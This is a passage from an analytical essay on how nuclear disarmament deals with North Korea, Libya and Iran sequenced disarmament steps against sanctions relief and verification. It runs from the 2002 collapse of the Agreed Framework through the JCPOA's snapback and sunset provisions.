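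The agreement ended over a different programme, uranium enrichment, which offers a second route to a bomb and needs no reactor. In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang with intelligence that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium. On 16 October the United States announced that the officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. According to KEDO, its board suspended fuel oil deliveries from December, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of that month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO halted construction in December 2003 and formally ended the project in May 2006.

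A secret enrichment programme was inconsistent with the agreement, as Gallucci himself had said six months earlier. How advanced it was remains disputed. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that analysts had only moderate confidence that it still existed, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon. So the suspicion was sound, even if the claims made in 2002 were overstated. But the United States and its partners responded to a programme they could not yet find by stopping the oil, and so gave up a freeze that inspectors could verify. North Korea reprocessed the stored fuel and tested a bomb in October 2006.

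The Clinton administration had handled such a suspicion differently in 1998, when it suspected secret nuclear work at an underground site. The agreement had no clause on such inspections, but the administration made clear that North Korea could lose the oil and the reactors, and Americans visited the site twice. In 2002 officials in Washington were much less willing to bargain for access again.

### The 2005 statement and the quarrel over "an appropriate time"

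China hosted the next round of diplomacy, the Six-Party Talks, which also included Japan, Russia, South Korea, North Korea and the United States. On 19 September 2005 the six countries agreed on a joint statement, whose text is in *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005). North Korea committed to abandoning "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and to rejoining the Non-Proliferation Treaty "at an early date". The others offered energy aid and steps towards normal relations. All six agreed to proceed in phases on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

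The statement did not pair any specific action with another. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, noted that it was only a statement of principles and that the parties had put off deciding the order of events until November. On the hardest question, whether North Korea would get a light-water reactor, the other five parties agreed to discuss the matter "at an appropriate time".

Within about a day, each government had interpreted that wording as requiring the other to act first. In a closing statement, the American delegation said that the time would be appropriate only after North Korea had verifiably eliminated its nuclear weapons and programmes and returned to the treaty. North Korea's foreign ministry answered that the United States should not even dream of disarmament before providing the reactors.

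A dispute over frozen funds then stopped the talks. A few days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. American officials considered this law enforcement, separate from the nuclear talks, but North Korea treated it as a new sanction and stayed away from the talks until after its nuclear test.

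### From the 2007 agreements to the verification dispute

Two agreements in 2007 set out the matched steps that the joint statement lacked. Under the first, in February, North Korea would shut down Yongbyon and readmit inspectors in exchange for an initial 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It waited for the Macau money before acting. In June, The Washington Times (2007) reported that the IAEA had agreed on monitoring arrangements during its first visit to the reactor since 2002. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July.

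Under the second agreement, in October, North Korea would *disable* three plants at Yongbyon and hand over a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. Disabling meant removing or damaging enough equipment that a restart would take many months. In return, North Korea would receive energy aid worth up to a million tons of oil in all, and the United States would move to take it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism "in parallel with" its actions. The agreement did not require a plan for verifying the declaration before North Korea was removed from the list.

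North Korea delivered its declaration in June 2008, six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day in front of television cameras. It had also given the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, on which American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium. Bush told Congress that he intended to remove North Korea from the terrorism list, which he could do after 45 days.

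The 45 days passed in August and North Korea was still on the list. The United States now wanted North Korea to agree first to a verification protocol that would give inspectors wide access and let them take samples. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had acknowledged that Washington was moving verification from the third phase of the process to the second. North Korea said that it had carried out its side of the exchange and that the Americans had added a condition. It stopped disabling the plants, began to restore them and barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant.

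North Korea had the better case on the wording of the October 2007 agreement, but the American concern was legitimate. North Korea had made a false declaration in 1992, which the IAEA caught by sampling, so a new declaration that nobody could check was worth little. Because sampling had exposed the earlier declaration, it was also the method North Korea most wanted to avoid.

The compromise solved neither problem. After talks in Pyongyang in early October, the State Department announced that North Korea had accepted sampling and "forensic activities", along with access to undeclared sites by mutual consent. On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the list. But part of the understanding was oral, and in November North Korea said it had agreed in writing only to site visits, a review of documents and interviews with technical staff. When the six governments met in December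 to draft a verification protocol, North Korea refused to include sampling, and the talks ended without one.

By removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, the United States had given up its best remaining incentive in return for an assurance it could not document. It could not simply reverse the decision, because listing a country requires a finding that it has supported terrorism, and it did not relist North Korea until November 2017. The material loss was small, since many other American sanctions still applied. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second bomb in May.

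### Hanoi, February 2019

By the time President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and missiles that could probably reach the United States, so it had weapons to trade as well as a programme. At their first meeting, in Singapore in June 2018, they had agreed on the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" without defining the term or setting the order of steps. In January 2019 Stephen Biegun, the American envoy, said that the United States was ready to pursue the Singapore commitments "simultaneously and in parallel".

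North Korea offered to close Yongbyon. Its foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said after the summit that technicians from both countries would permanently dismantle all the plutonium and uranium production facilities there in the presence of American experts. That would have covered the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the enrichment plant revealed in 2010. Yongbyon was North Korea's only known source of plutonium. Closing it would not have affected finished weapons, missiles or any enrichment plant elsewhere, and Ri did not mention a baseline declaration.

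The two governments gave different accounts of the sanctions relief North Korea had sought. Trump told reporters that it had wanted all the sanctions lifted. Ri said at a late-night press conference that it had asked only for partial relief, from the parts of five of the eleven UN resolutions that affected the civilian economy. All five resolutions dated from 2016 and 2017.

These accounts are closer than they seem. The earlier UN sanctions aimed mainly at weapons, luxury goods and named companies. The five resolutions on North Korea's list, out of eleven, imposed most of the economic pressure. They banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited oil imports and required other countries to send North Korean workers home. The US government had estimated in 2017 that the bans covered more than 90% of the country's recorded exports. An American official who briefed reporters afterwards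 agreed that North Korea had not asked to end the restrictions on weapons, but said that relief on that scale would have meant subsidizing a weapons programme that was still running.

The Americans asked for more than Yongbyon. Ri said they had insisted on one further step, and Trump indicated that he had raised a second enrichment site. Reuters later reported that he had also handed Kim a paper calling on North Korea to transfer its weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. According to South Korean press reports, the North Korean diplomat Choe Son Hui claimed that Trump had been open to lifting sanctions with a snapback, but that his advisers had objected. No American account confirms this. In March Biegun said that the United States would not do denuclearization "incrementally".

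### Whether denuclearization had to come first

Those who wanted North Korea to disarm before any relief could point to 25 years of experience. North Korea had taken oil in exchange for freezing plants that it later restarted, and had kept its past production hidden. Koch and colleagues judge that its concessions on compliance were even more limited than those of Germany in the 1920s or Iraq. They think it looked for temporary compromise only under military threat, and they criticize the United States for turning from threats to inducements after signing the Agreed Framework. By 2019 North Korea also had bombs, so it could close its factories, collect the relief and remain a nuclear power.

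In *"Final and Fully Verifiable" Denuclearization*, Thomas Spoehr (2019), a retired general at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, called for a denuclearization agreement with permanent limits, a detailed timeline and an inspectorate that the United States would lead or help to lead. He blamed the Agreed Framework's vagueness for many of its disputes. But he deliberately left open how disarmament steps should relate to sanctions relief, and an agreement as precise as he wanted could still be divided into phases.

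Richard Nephew, who had worked on sanctions in the American negotiations with Iran, argued for a phased approach in the 38 North article of November 2018. He accepted that North Korea might be offering sites it no longer needed, and that Yongbyon might be only "the tip of the iceberg". He still favored starting with Yongbyon, because closing it would remove capacity that North Korea could use to rebuild if the talks failed. He also argued that each side needed an early, tangible result, and cited KEDO, whose slow reactor construction had made every other negotiation with North Korea harder.

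He proposed modest concessions in exchange for Yongbyon. Besides consumer-goods ventures, he suggested licences for a defined list of goods, such as fuel oil and food. He regretted that South Korea had already promised to reopen a joint industrial park and a tourist resort in the North, because the allies could have offered these as part of the same package. He wanted the United States to commit to lifting specified restrictions, but not to promise investment or growth, which it could not deliver. He argued that sanctions evasion by Chinese and Russian companies had to be punished even during talks, since it gave North Korea relief without requiring anything in return.

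Nephew would have modelled his snapback on the one in the Iran deal, which any one permanent member of the Security Council could trigger. He admitted that North Korea would be wary of this, but argued that it had its own snapback because its scientists would always know how to restart the programme.

The Hanoi summit did not really test his proposal, because North Korea asked for far more than he would have offered in return for Yongbyon, and the United States asked for far more than Yongbyon. The earlier record gives phasing some support. Phasing kept North Korea's plutonium programme idle under inspection between 1994 and 2002, at a cost to KEDO of a little over a billion dollars, while neither the demand for full disarmament nor the sanctions of later years stopped North Korea from building weapons. But phasing never produced a verified account of North Korea's past nuclear activities,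 because both deals broke down before inspectors could establish one.

Talks between officials in Stockholm failed in October 2019, and North Korea has since rejected the goal of denuclearization. It declared its nuclear status irreversible in a 2022 law and wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution the next year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, which made evasion easier and sanctions relief less valuable as an incentive. In September 2025 Kim said that he could talk to the United States if it dropped its demand for denuclearization. By the start of 2026, the two governments disagreed about whether North Korea should disarm at all, and were no longer arguing about who should move first.

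## Libya 2003–2011: rapid dismantlement and stepwise relief

While the Agreed Framework with North Korea was collapsing, Libya offered to disarm. In March 2003 the head of Libyan intelligence told British intelligence officers that his government was willing to give up its banned weapons. After nine months of secret talks, on 19 December, Libya publicly renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to give up any missile that could carry 500 kg further than 300 km. The United States had banned most trade with Libya since 1986 because of its support for terrorism, and it lifted the ban in stages as Libya disarmed. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* gives most of these dates:

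| Date | What Libya surrendered or destroyed | What the United States lifted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including nuclear weapon designs, centrifuge parts and missile guidance systems | Nothing yet |
| February 2004 | Began destroying chemical munitions | Travel ban; oil companies could negotiate their return (26 February) |
| March 2004 | Finished destroying 3,563 empty chemical bombs; shipped out its remaining centrifuge equipment and five Scud-C missiles; returned 13 kg of highly enriched uranium fuel to Russia | Nothing further |
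| April 2004 | Undertook to modify its older Scud-B missiles | Bans on most trade, finance and investment (23 April) |
| September 2004 | Agreed to eliminate the Scud-Bs instead | Remaining trade ban, asset freeze and ban on direct flights (20 September) |
| May–June 2006 | No new weapons step | Terrorism listing and the arms export ban that went with it |

Libya acted first, and the United States responded soon after each step. In February, the White House promised in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Libya* (2004) to improve relations "on a careful, step-by-step basis". By the time the United States reopened trade in April, nearly all of Libya's declared nuclear programme had left the country. The April step, announced in the White House's *U.S. Eases Economic Embargo Against Libya* (2004), left Libyan assets frozen and Libya on the terrorism list, so the United States still had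 further relief to offer.

The two governments published no schedule matching each Libyan step to an American one. Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, wrote in 2004 that the negotiators had explicitly offered to lift sanctions in exchange for verified dismantlement. In each public statement, the White House listed what Libya had done and then announced the relief. The governments therefore had no phrase like "an appropriate time" to quarrel over, but Libya also had no text to invoke if the relief stopped. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, saw the risk. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who visited him in January 2004, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that Gaddafi had said "my major concern is that your country will abandon me".

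### Why the exchange could be completed

Libya had very little to hold back. Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, describe a nuclear programme that Libya had bought largely from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but received only two complete ones. It had planned three groups of older centrifuges and finished only the smallest, which had nine machines. Inspectors found other equipment in unopened crates. Libya also had drawings of a nuclear weapon, but told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to assess them.

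Libya shipped its centrifuges to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Removing the equipment was quicker and more final than freezing it in place, as North Korea had done with its facilities at Yongbyon. Because foreign companies had made all the components, Libya could not easily replace them, especially after Khan's network came to light. The removal also left no idle machinery that inspectors would have to monitor for years or that Libya could restart if the politics changed.

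The secret talks also helped because neither side had to defend an opening position in front of its critics, and because the American and British governments had a fair idea of what Libya owned before it made its promise public. Their intelligence officers visited Libya in October and December 2003, interviewed scientists and compared what they heard with their own information.

Libya's admissions also drew a much milder response than Iraq's, each of which had led to more inspections and delayed relief further. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, which required the board to report it to the Security Council. The board did so "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for correcting its failures. The Council then commended Libya's cooperation.

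Why Gaddafi agreed is disputed. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq and the October 2003 interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Weldon testified that Gaddafi had twice told him he did not want to be another Saddam Hussein. But in secret talks in 1999, Libya had already offered to give up its chemical weapons, and Washington had told it to settle the Lockerbie case first. Libya's prime minister later said that the programmes had used up scarce resources for little military or political benefit. If so, Libya was giving up something it did not value highly, which would have made moving first much easier.

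### Lockerbie and the UN sanctions

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 to make it cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners, not because of its weapons. One of the airliners, Pan Am Flight 103, had exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people. The Council suspended the sanctions in April 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects for trial, and lifted them on 12 September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing and agreed to pay $2.7 billion in compensation.

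The UN lifted its sanctions because of the Lockerbie settlement, three months before Libya renounced its weapons. The United States abstained in the Security Council vote and kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programmes among its reasons. The Washington Institute argues from this timing that it was the American sanctions that mattered in Libya's decision to disarm.

Libya also used the compensation to press for relief from the American sanctions. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that Libya divided the $10 million for each victim's family into three payments:

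- $4 million when the UN sanctions ended
- $4 million when the American sanctions ended
- $2 million when the United States took Libya off the terrorism list

This gave bereaved families a financial interest in ending the sanctions. Libya set a deadline of April 2004 for lifting them, later extended to July. If the United States missed it, each family would get only $1 million more. The United States missed both dates, but when it lifted the trade ban in September, the White House still expected Libya to pay the families more than $1 billion (*Statement by the Press Secretary*, 2004).

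The last payment, $2 million per family, was harder to secure. Libya would not say publicly whether it would make the payment once it was off the terrorism list (Blanchard, 2006, *Libya*). The two governments did not settle the outstanding claims until August 2008, long after the United States had granted the relief that was supposed to trigger the payment. Under the agreement they signed that month, Libya paid $1.5 billion for Lockerbie and other attacks.

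### What certification had covered

On 22 September 2004, two days after the main sanctions ended, DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification, told Congress that the work was "essentially complete". In her testimony, *Completion of Verification Work in Libya* (2004), she said that the last American team had left Tripoli on the day President Bush lifted the sanctions. According to Arms Control Today, her standard was "reasonable certainty" that Libya had eliminated its programmes or "set in place the elimination of" them.

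The second part of that standard covered much unfinished work. Libya had destroyed its empty bombs but still had all its mustard agent, a chemical that blisters the skin and lungs. In June 2007, a year after the last relief, it cancelled a contract for US help in destroying the agent. Bollfrass reports in *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement* that Libya objected to the terms on liability, cost-sharing and ownership of the equipment. Libya did not begin destroying the mustard until October 2010. The delay may have had technical causes, but the United States had no sanctions left to lift as an incentive.

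The IAEA took longer than Washington to reach a conclusion. It investigated Libya's past nuclear work until September 2008, when it found that Libya had addressed all the outstanding issues, though some gaps remained. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA reported that boxes of information about sensitive projects, including a plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs, appeared to be missing, and that Libya could not explain why.

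A more serious omission came to light after Gaddafi's fall. In November 2011, Libya's new authorities told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) about chemical weapons that the old government had never declared. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, which consisted of mustard agent and munitions, mainly artillery shells (OPCW 2012). The new declaration raised Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. Libya had declared about 24.7 tonnes in 2004, omitting roughly 6% of its stock.

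Accounts differ on whether the hidden shells were loaded. In CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*, an OPCW spokesman said in January 2012 that they were not, and were therefore not ready to use. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) described the undeclared munitions as loaded with mustard. If the later account is right, Libya declared its bulk agent and empty bombs but kept back its only filled weapons.

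The inspectors had been right about what Libya declared, but the declaration was incomplete. Nobody used chemical weapons in the 2011 war, and the undeclared quantity was small, so the omission would probably have passed the American and Soviet test of military significance, but it would have failed the Security Council's test for Iraq, which had to give up *all* its chemical weapons. No comparable omission came to light in the nuclear programme. A store of uranium concentrate turned up in an abandoned warehouse in September 2011, but the material was not suitable for a weapon.

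### Security after disarmament

In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, and the protests grew into a civil war. On 17 March the Security Council authorized a no-fly zone, which NATO enforced until October. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

The intervention did not break the disarmament bargain. The United States had lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift, and it intervened because of the attacks on civilians. Nobody had promised Gaddafi protection in such a case. The closest Bush came was to say in December 2003 that Libya could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations". Britain promised in a June 2006 letter to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help strengthen Libya's defences. The letter offered no protection against conventional air strikes, and Britain took part in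 the 2011 bombing.

In November 2004, two months after the main sanctions ended, Gaddafi complained to the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that Libya had received no security guarantees. He added that if Libya got no proper reward, other countries would not follow its example.

Western governments intervened against Gaddafi in 2011 even though they stood to lose oil contracts and cooperation against terrorism. By then both sides had carried out nearly all their steps, whereas much of the bargaining over sequencing concerns the danger that one side will default on the last step. Dividing the exchange into smaller steps does not remove the risk Libya faced, because a disarmed state stays vulnerable for as long as it remains disarmed. A written guarantee might have made an attack politically harder, but Libya could not have enforced it, and few governments would agree in advance to stand aside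 whatever a ruler did to his own population.

### The dispute over the "Libya model"

American officials hoped other governments would copy Libya. Hart and Kile quote the Bush administration's claim that Libya was a "powerful precedent" for surrendering such weapons "without a regime change", citing, among other sources, a June 2004 speech by John Bolton, then a senior State Department official. In January 2004, Weldon urged Gaddafi to tell North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, that the United States had not tried to overthrow him. When Condoleezza Rice announced the end of the terrorism listing in May 2006, she called Libya "an important model" for North Korea and Iran, the Mail & Guardian reported.

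North Korea cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. On 22 March 2011, three days after the bombing of Libya began, its foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes.

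Bolton revived the phrase in April 2018, shortly after becoming President Trump's national security adviser, as the United States and North Korea prepared for the Singapore summit. He said on television that the administration had "very much in mind the Libya model from 2003, 2004", though he acknowledged that Libya's programme had been much smaller. In May he spoke of taking North Korea's weapons to Oak Ridge. He meant rapid and complete disarmament, with the main rewards to follow. North Korean officials took the phrase as a reference to Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011. Trump encouraged that reading when he said he was not following the Libya model, then described the destruction of Gaddafi's government as the likely result if North Korea refused a deal.

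Bolton's version was incomplete even as an account of 2004, because it left out the early relief. Libya surrendered its most sensitive nuclear equipment before it got anything in return, but the United States restored most trade five months before declaring verification essentially complete, and years before Libya had destroyed its mustard agent. A North Korean negotiator could have cited the same record to support a step-for-step exchange.

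The usual reply to North Korea's reading is that Gaddafi gave up nothing that would have saved him. He had no bomb and no working enrichment plant. Khan's network, his main supplier, would have been gone whether or not he disarmed, so he might well have had no weapon by 2011 even if he had continued the program. Libya still had about 11 tonnes of declared mustard agent when the uprising began, which did not deter the intervention, although Libya had already destroyed the bombs designed to carry the agent.

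This is a good answer to the claim that disarmament caused Gaddafi's fall, although nobody can know how far a determined Libya would have got in eight years. It is much less reassuring to a government that already has nuclear weapons. In May 2018 Kim Kye Gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, made the same distinction, calling it absurd to compare North Korea, a nuclear-armed state, with Libya, which had only been at an early stage of development.

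## Iran 2013–2025: relief on inspectors' reports, and the return of sanctions

Iran stood between Libya and North Korea. It had no bomb, but it had more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, and could build more by itself. Centrifuges *enrich* uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. By 2013 Iran was enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, officially for a research reactor in Tehran. Reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. In 2006 the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching. American and European sanctions had since cut its oil exports and restricted its access to about $100 billion of its own money abroad.

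### The 2013 interim deal

On 24 November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), a six-month deal that they could renew while they negotiated a permanent one. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%. It would dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20% and convert the rest to an oxide for reactor fuel. It would also install no additional centrifuges and give inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants.

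In return the powers suspended some sanctions, including those on petrochemicals and gold, and let Iran recover $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue in eight payments. USIP's *White House* (2014), a page from the United States Institute of Peace, reproduces the American government's schedule. Every payment depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments, and three had a further condition:

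| Date in 2014 | Payment | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | None |
| 1 March | $450 million | Iran has finished half of the required dilution |
| 7 March | $550 million | None |
| 10 April | $550 million | None |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran has finished all of the required dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | None |
| 17 June | $550 million | None |
| 20 July | $550 million | Iran has fulfilled all its commitments |

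This was a step-for-step exchange of the kind Schelling recommended. If Iran had stopped diluting in March, it would have lost the next payment, and the powers would have lost only what they had already paid. The main sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place. RFE/RL quoted American officials calling the relief "limited, temporary, targeted, and reversible", though they could not have recovered money Iran had spent. The last payment fell on the last day, so Iran had something to gain until the end. Both sides also wanted the permanent deal, which gave them a reason not to cheat on the final step of the temporary one.

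The IAEA confirmed in April that Iran had finished the dilution on time. The Arms Control Association found that both sides had kept their main commitments, although Iran reportedly had trouble moving some of the released money into its own banks. The United Nations (2016) records that the parties extended the deal twice, first to November 2014 and then to June 2015. The first extension gave Iran another $2.8 billion, and the second gave it $700 million a month. In exchange, Iran turned more of its 20% oxide into fuel plates and accepted no-notice inspections of its centrifuge workshops.

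Hibbs (2014) explains in *Verification and the Iran Deal* that negotiators of the interim deal first planned four steps, then kept only the first and last so that they could agree sooner. He asked whether the IAEA had to resolve every question about Iran's suspected past work on weapons before the Security Council lifted its sanctions. He warned that the powers might press the agency to accept weak answers if they were in a hurry.

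### Four dates for the permanent deal

The permanent agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. Six days later the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the full text attached. The parties gave names to the main dates. *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018), a chart by the law firm Arent Fox, calculates the latest possible dates for the last two.

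| Stage | Trigger | What Iran owed | What the others owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Council's endorsement | Notice that it would apply the Additional Protocol; preparations for the nuclear cuts | Waivers and regulations lifting sanctions, signed but not yet in effect |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | An IAEA report that Iran had completed a list of nuclear steps | Completion of that list | An end to the main UN, EU and US nuclear sanctions |
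| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 at the latest | Eight years from Adoption Day, or an IAEA conclusion that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first | An attempt to ratify the Additional Protocol | An end to most remaining EU sanctions; an American attempt to repeal sanctions laws |
| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Ten years from Adoption Day, unless UN sanctions had returned | No new step | An end to Resolution 2231 and the last EU nuclear sanctions |

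On Adoption Day, the United States issued sanctions waivers and the EU adopted a regulation lifting sanctions, both to take effect only on Implementation Day. This reduced a practical risk for Iran. If the other governments had waited until Iran dismantled its centrifuges to begin drafting their legal orders, Iran could have waited months for relief while opponents in Washington or Brussels looked for ways to block it. The arrangement worked a little like escrow, although the governments could still have revoked the waivers and the regulation.

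Iran also had to answer the IAEA's questions about past weapons work before relief began. The agency reported in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb until the end of 2003, with some activity afterwards. Iran had denied any such effort. The agency's board nevertheless closed the matter on 15 December, according to Iran Watch's *February 2016 Board Report* (2016). The six powers had promised in July to propose a resolution aimed at closing it, before anyone knew what the assessment would conclude. Hibbs had been right to worry, because Iran had to take part in the inquiry but did not have to give a full account. The powers dropped their demand for a confession in return for limits on Iran's future activities.

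### Implementation Day

The list of steps for Implementation Day was long but finite. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) went through it item by item, using the numbering in the agreement, and confirmed that by 16 January 2016 Iran had completed it:

- **Natanz** had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed for production, all of the oldest type. Davenport (2016), in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*, puts the earlier number at over 16,000.
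- **Fordow**, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, had at most 1,044 centrifuges, none of them enriching uranium, and no nuclear material.
- **The enriched uranium stockpile** was no more than 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms. In November 2014 Iran had held about 7,400 kg of gas enriched to up to 5%. It had shipped the excess abroad or diluted it to natural uranium.
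- **The Arak reactor**, which could have produced plutonium, no longer had its core vessel. Iran had removed the vessel and filled its openings with concrete.

American officials estimated that these cuts lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

Some of the steps were much easier to reverse than others. The Arak vessel could not be reused, but Iran only moved its surplus centrifuges to a storage hall at Natanz, where the IAEA watched them continuously. Iran could have reinstalled them, though inspectors would have seen it. The agency also counted Iran's stock of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, which gave it a baseline for checking whether Iran was secretly building more machines. At Natanz it introduced a gamma-ray monitor that measured enrichment around the clock. Laboratory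 samples, by comparison, could take three weeks to give a result, Davenport notes.

Sanctions relief followed on the same day. Under Resolution 2231, the earlier UN sanctions resolutions ended when the Council received the IAEA's report, with no further vote. The EU lifted its oil embargo and unfroze Iranian banks' assets. The United States stopped penalizing foreign companies for most business with Iran, but kept most of its ban on trade by Americans. *The Iran Agreement and the Sanctions Question* (Wan 2015) gives an estimate of $100 billion for the assets Iran would regain, while the US Treasury thought Iran could freely use only about half of its foreign reserves.

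Much of the American relief only suspended sanctions, through waivers that a president could let lapse. Repeal of the sanctions laws would have to wait until Transition Day, and the administration promised only to seek it from Congress. The deal did not cover sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme. On 17 January, the day after Implementation Day, the US Treasury imposed new sanctions on eleven people and companies connected with Iran's missiles.

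### How one day settled the quarrel over timing

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had demanded that sanctions end immediately. The Obama administration wanted to suspend them in phases as Iran complied. Wan reports that on 9 July, five days before the deal, US Secretary of State John Kerry was still threatening to walk away over sanctions relief.

The parties resolved the dispute by separating the signing from the relief. Khamenei wanted sanctions to end in July 2015, but the powers gave up little until inspectors had confirmed Iran's cuts. Most of the relief then came at once rather than over years. Iran had to act first, but it controlled how quickly it did so, and it finished 90 days after Adoption Day.

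The initial sanctions relief depended on things IAEA inspectors could measure, such as the number of centrifuges and the weight of uranium. The inspectors did not first have to establish that Iran had no secret plant, which could have taken years. The parties left that question for Transition Day, which would arrive after eight years even if the IAEA had not settled it. Iraq's oil exports, by contrast, had depended on a finding that every disarmament task was complete.

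### Snapback, step by step

Since the UN sanctions ended without a vote, the Western powers wanted a way to restore them that Russia or China could not veto. Resolution 2231 and the JCPOA set out the procedure:

1. A party that believes another is in default complains to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. If it fails, foreign ministers have another 15 days. At the same time, or instead, a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion.
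3. The commission considers any opinion for up to five more days.
4. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
6. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the six old sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

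In the fifth step, the Council votes on keeping the sanctions lifted, so any permanent member can restore them by vetoing the draft, whereas a veto would normally block sanctions. Without extensions, the process takes about 65 days. A complainant can stop it by reporting within the last 30 days that the parties have resolved the issue. The restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies have already signed, if the business was consistent with the deal and the old resolutions.

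An IAEA report triggered the relief, but a single government could start reversing it if it believed Iran was in default. The resolution did not define "significant", and the advisory board's opinions were not binding. Wan called the arrangement a major win for the six powers, especially the United States.

Snapback's weakness was that it could punish only Iran. Iran could also use the dispute procedure, but if it took a complaint about another party's default to the Council, the remedy would be to restore sanctions on Iran. The JCPOA did not require a defaulting power to forfeit anything, such as money on deposit or a trade privilege. Iran's one real remedy was to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", which would give the other parties a reason to use snapback against it.

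Snapback also restored all the sanctions at once, so the Council could not use it to bring back a single sanction for a small breach. Iran had stated in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Using snapback would therefore probably end the deal, which made it a poor response to minor cheating.

### The argument over sunsets

Most of the deal's limits had an end date, and these sunsets became its most controversial feature. Many of the nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day:

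| Limit | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| UN limits on conventional arms sales | 5 years from Adoption Day | October 2020 |
| UN limits on missiles | 8 years from Adoption Day | October 2023 |
| 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to 3.67%, a 300 kg stockpile and no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
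| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Critics objected that the deal's limits on Iran's nuclear programme would expire with time, even if Iran's behaviour did not change. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the restrictions should stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening Israel. President Barack Obama conceded in an interview that April that after about 13 years Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero.

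The text supports the critics on one important point. Transition Day would come after eight years or on the IAEA's wider conclusion, "whichever is earlier", so relief could come early if the IAEA reached that conclusion but would come after eight years regardless. If the negotiators had written "whichever is later", Iran would have had to satisfy the inspectors about undeclared work before the missile limits ended.

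Defenders replied that Iran would never have signed such a clause. The IAEA's wider conclusion could take many years, and the United States had kept sanctions on Iraq whatever the inspectors found. A fixed date protected Iran from both risks. A test of general behaviour would also probably have been judged by a government hostile to Iran. Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date, and neither would the Additional Protocol once Iran ratified it. If Iran rushed to build a bomb in 2031, other governments could still respond, with 15 years of inspection records to help them.

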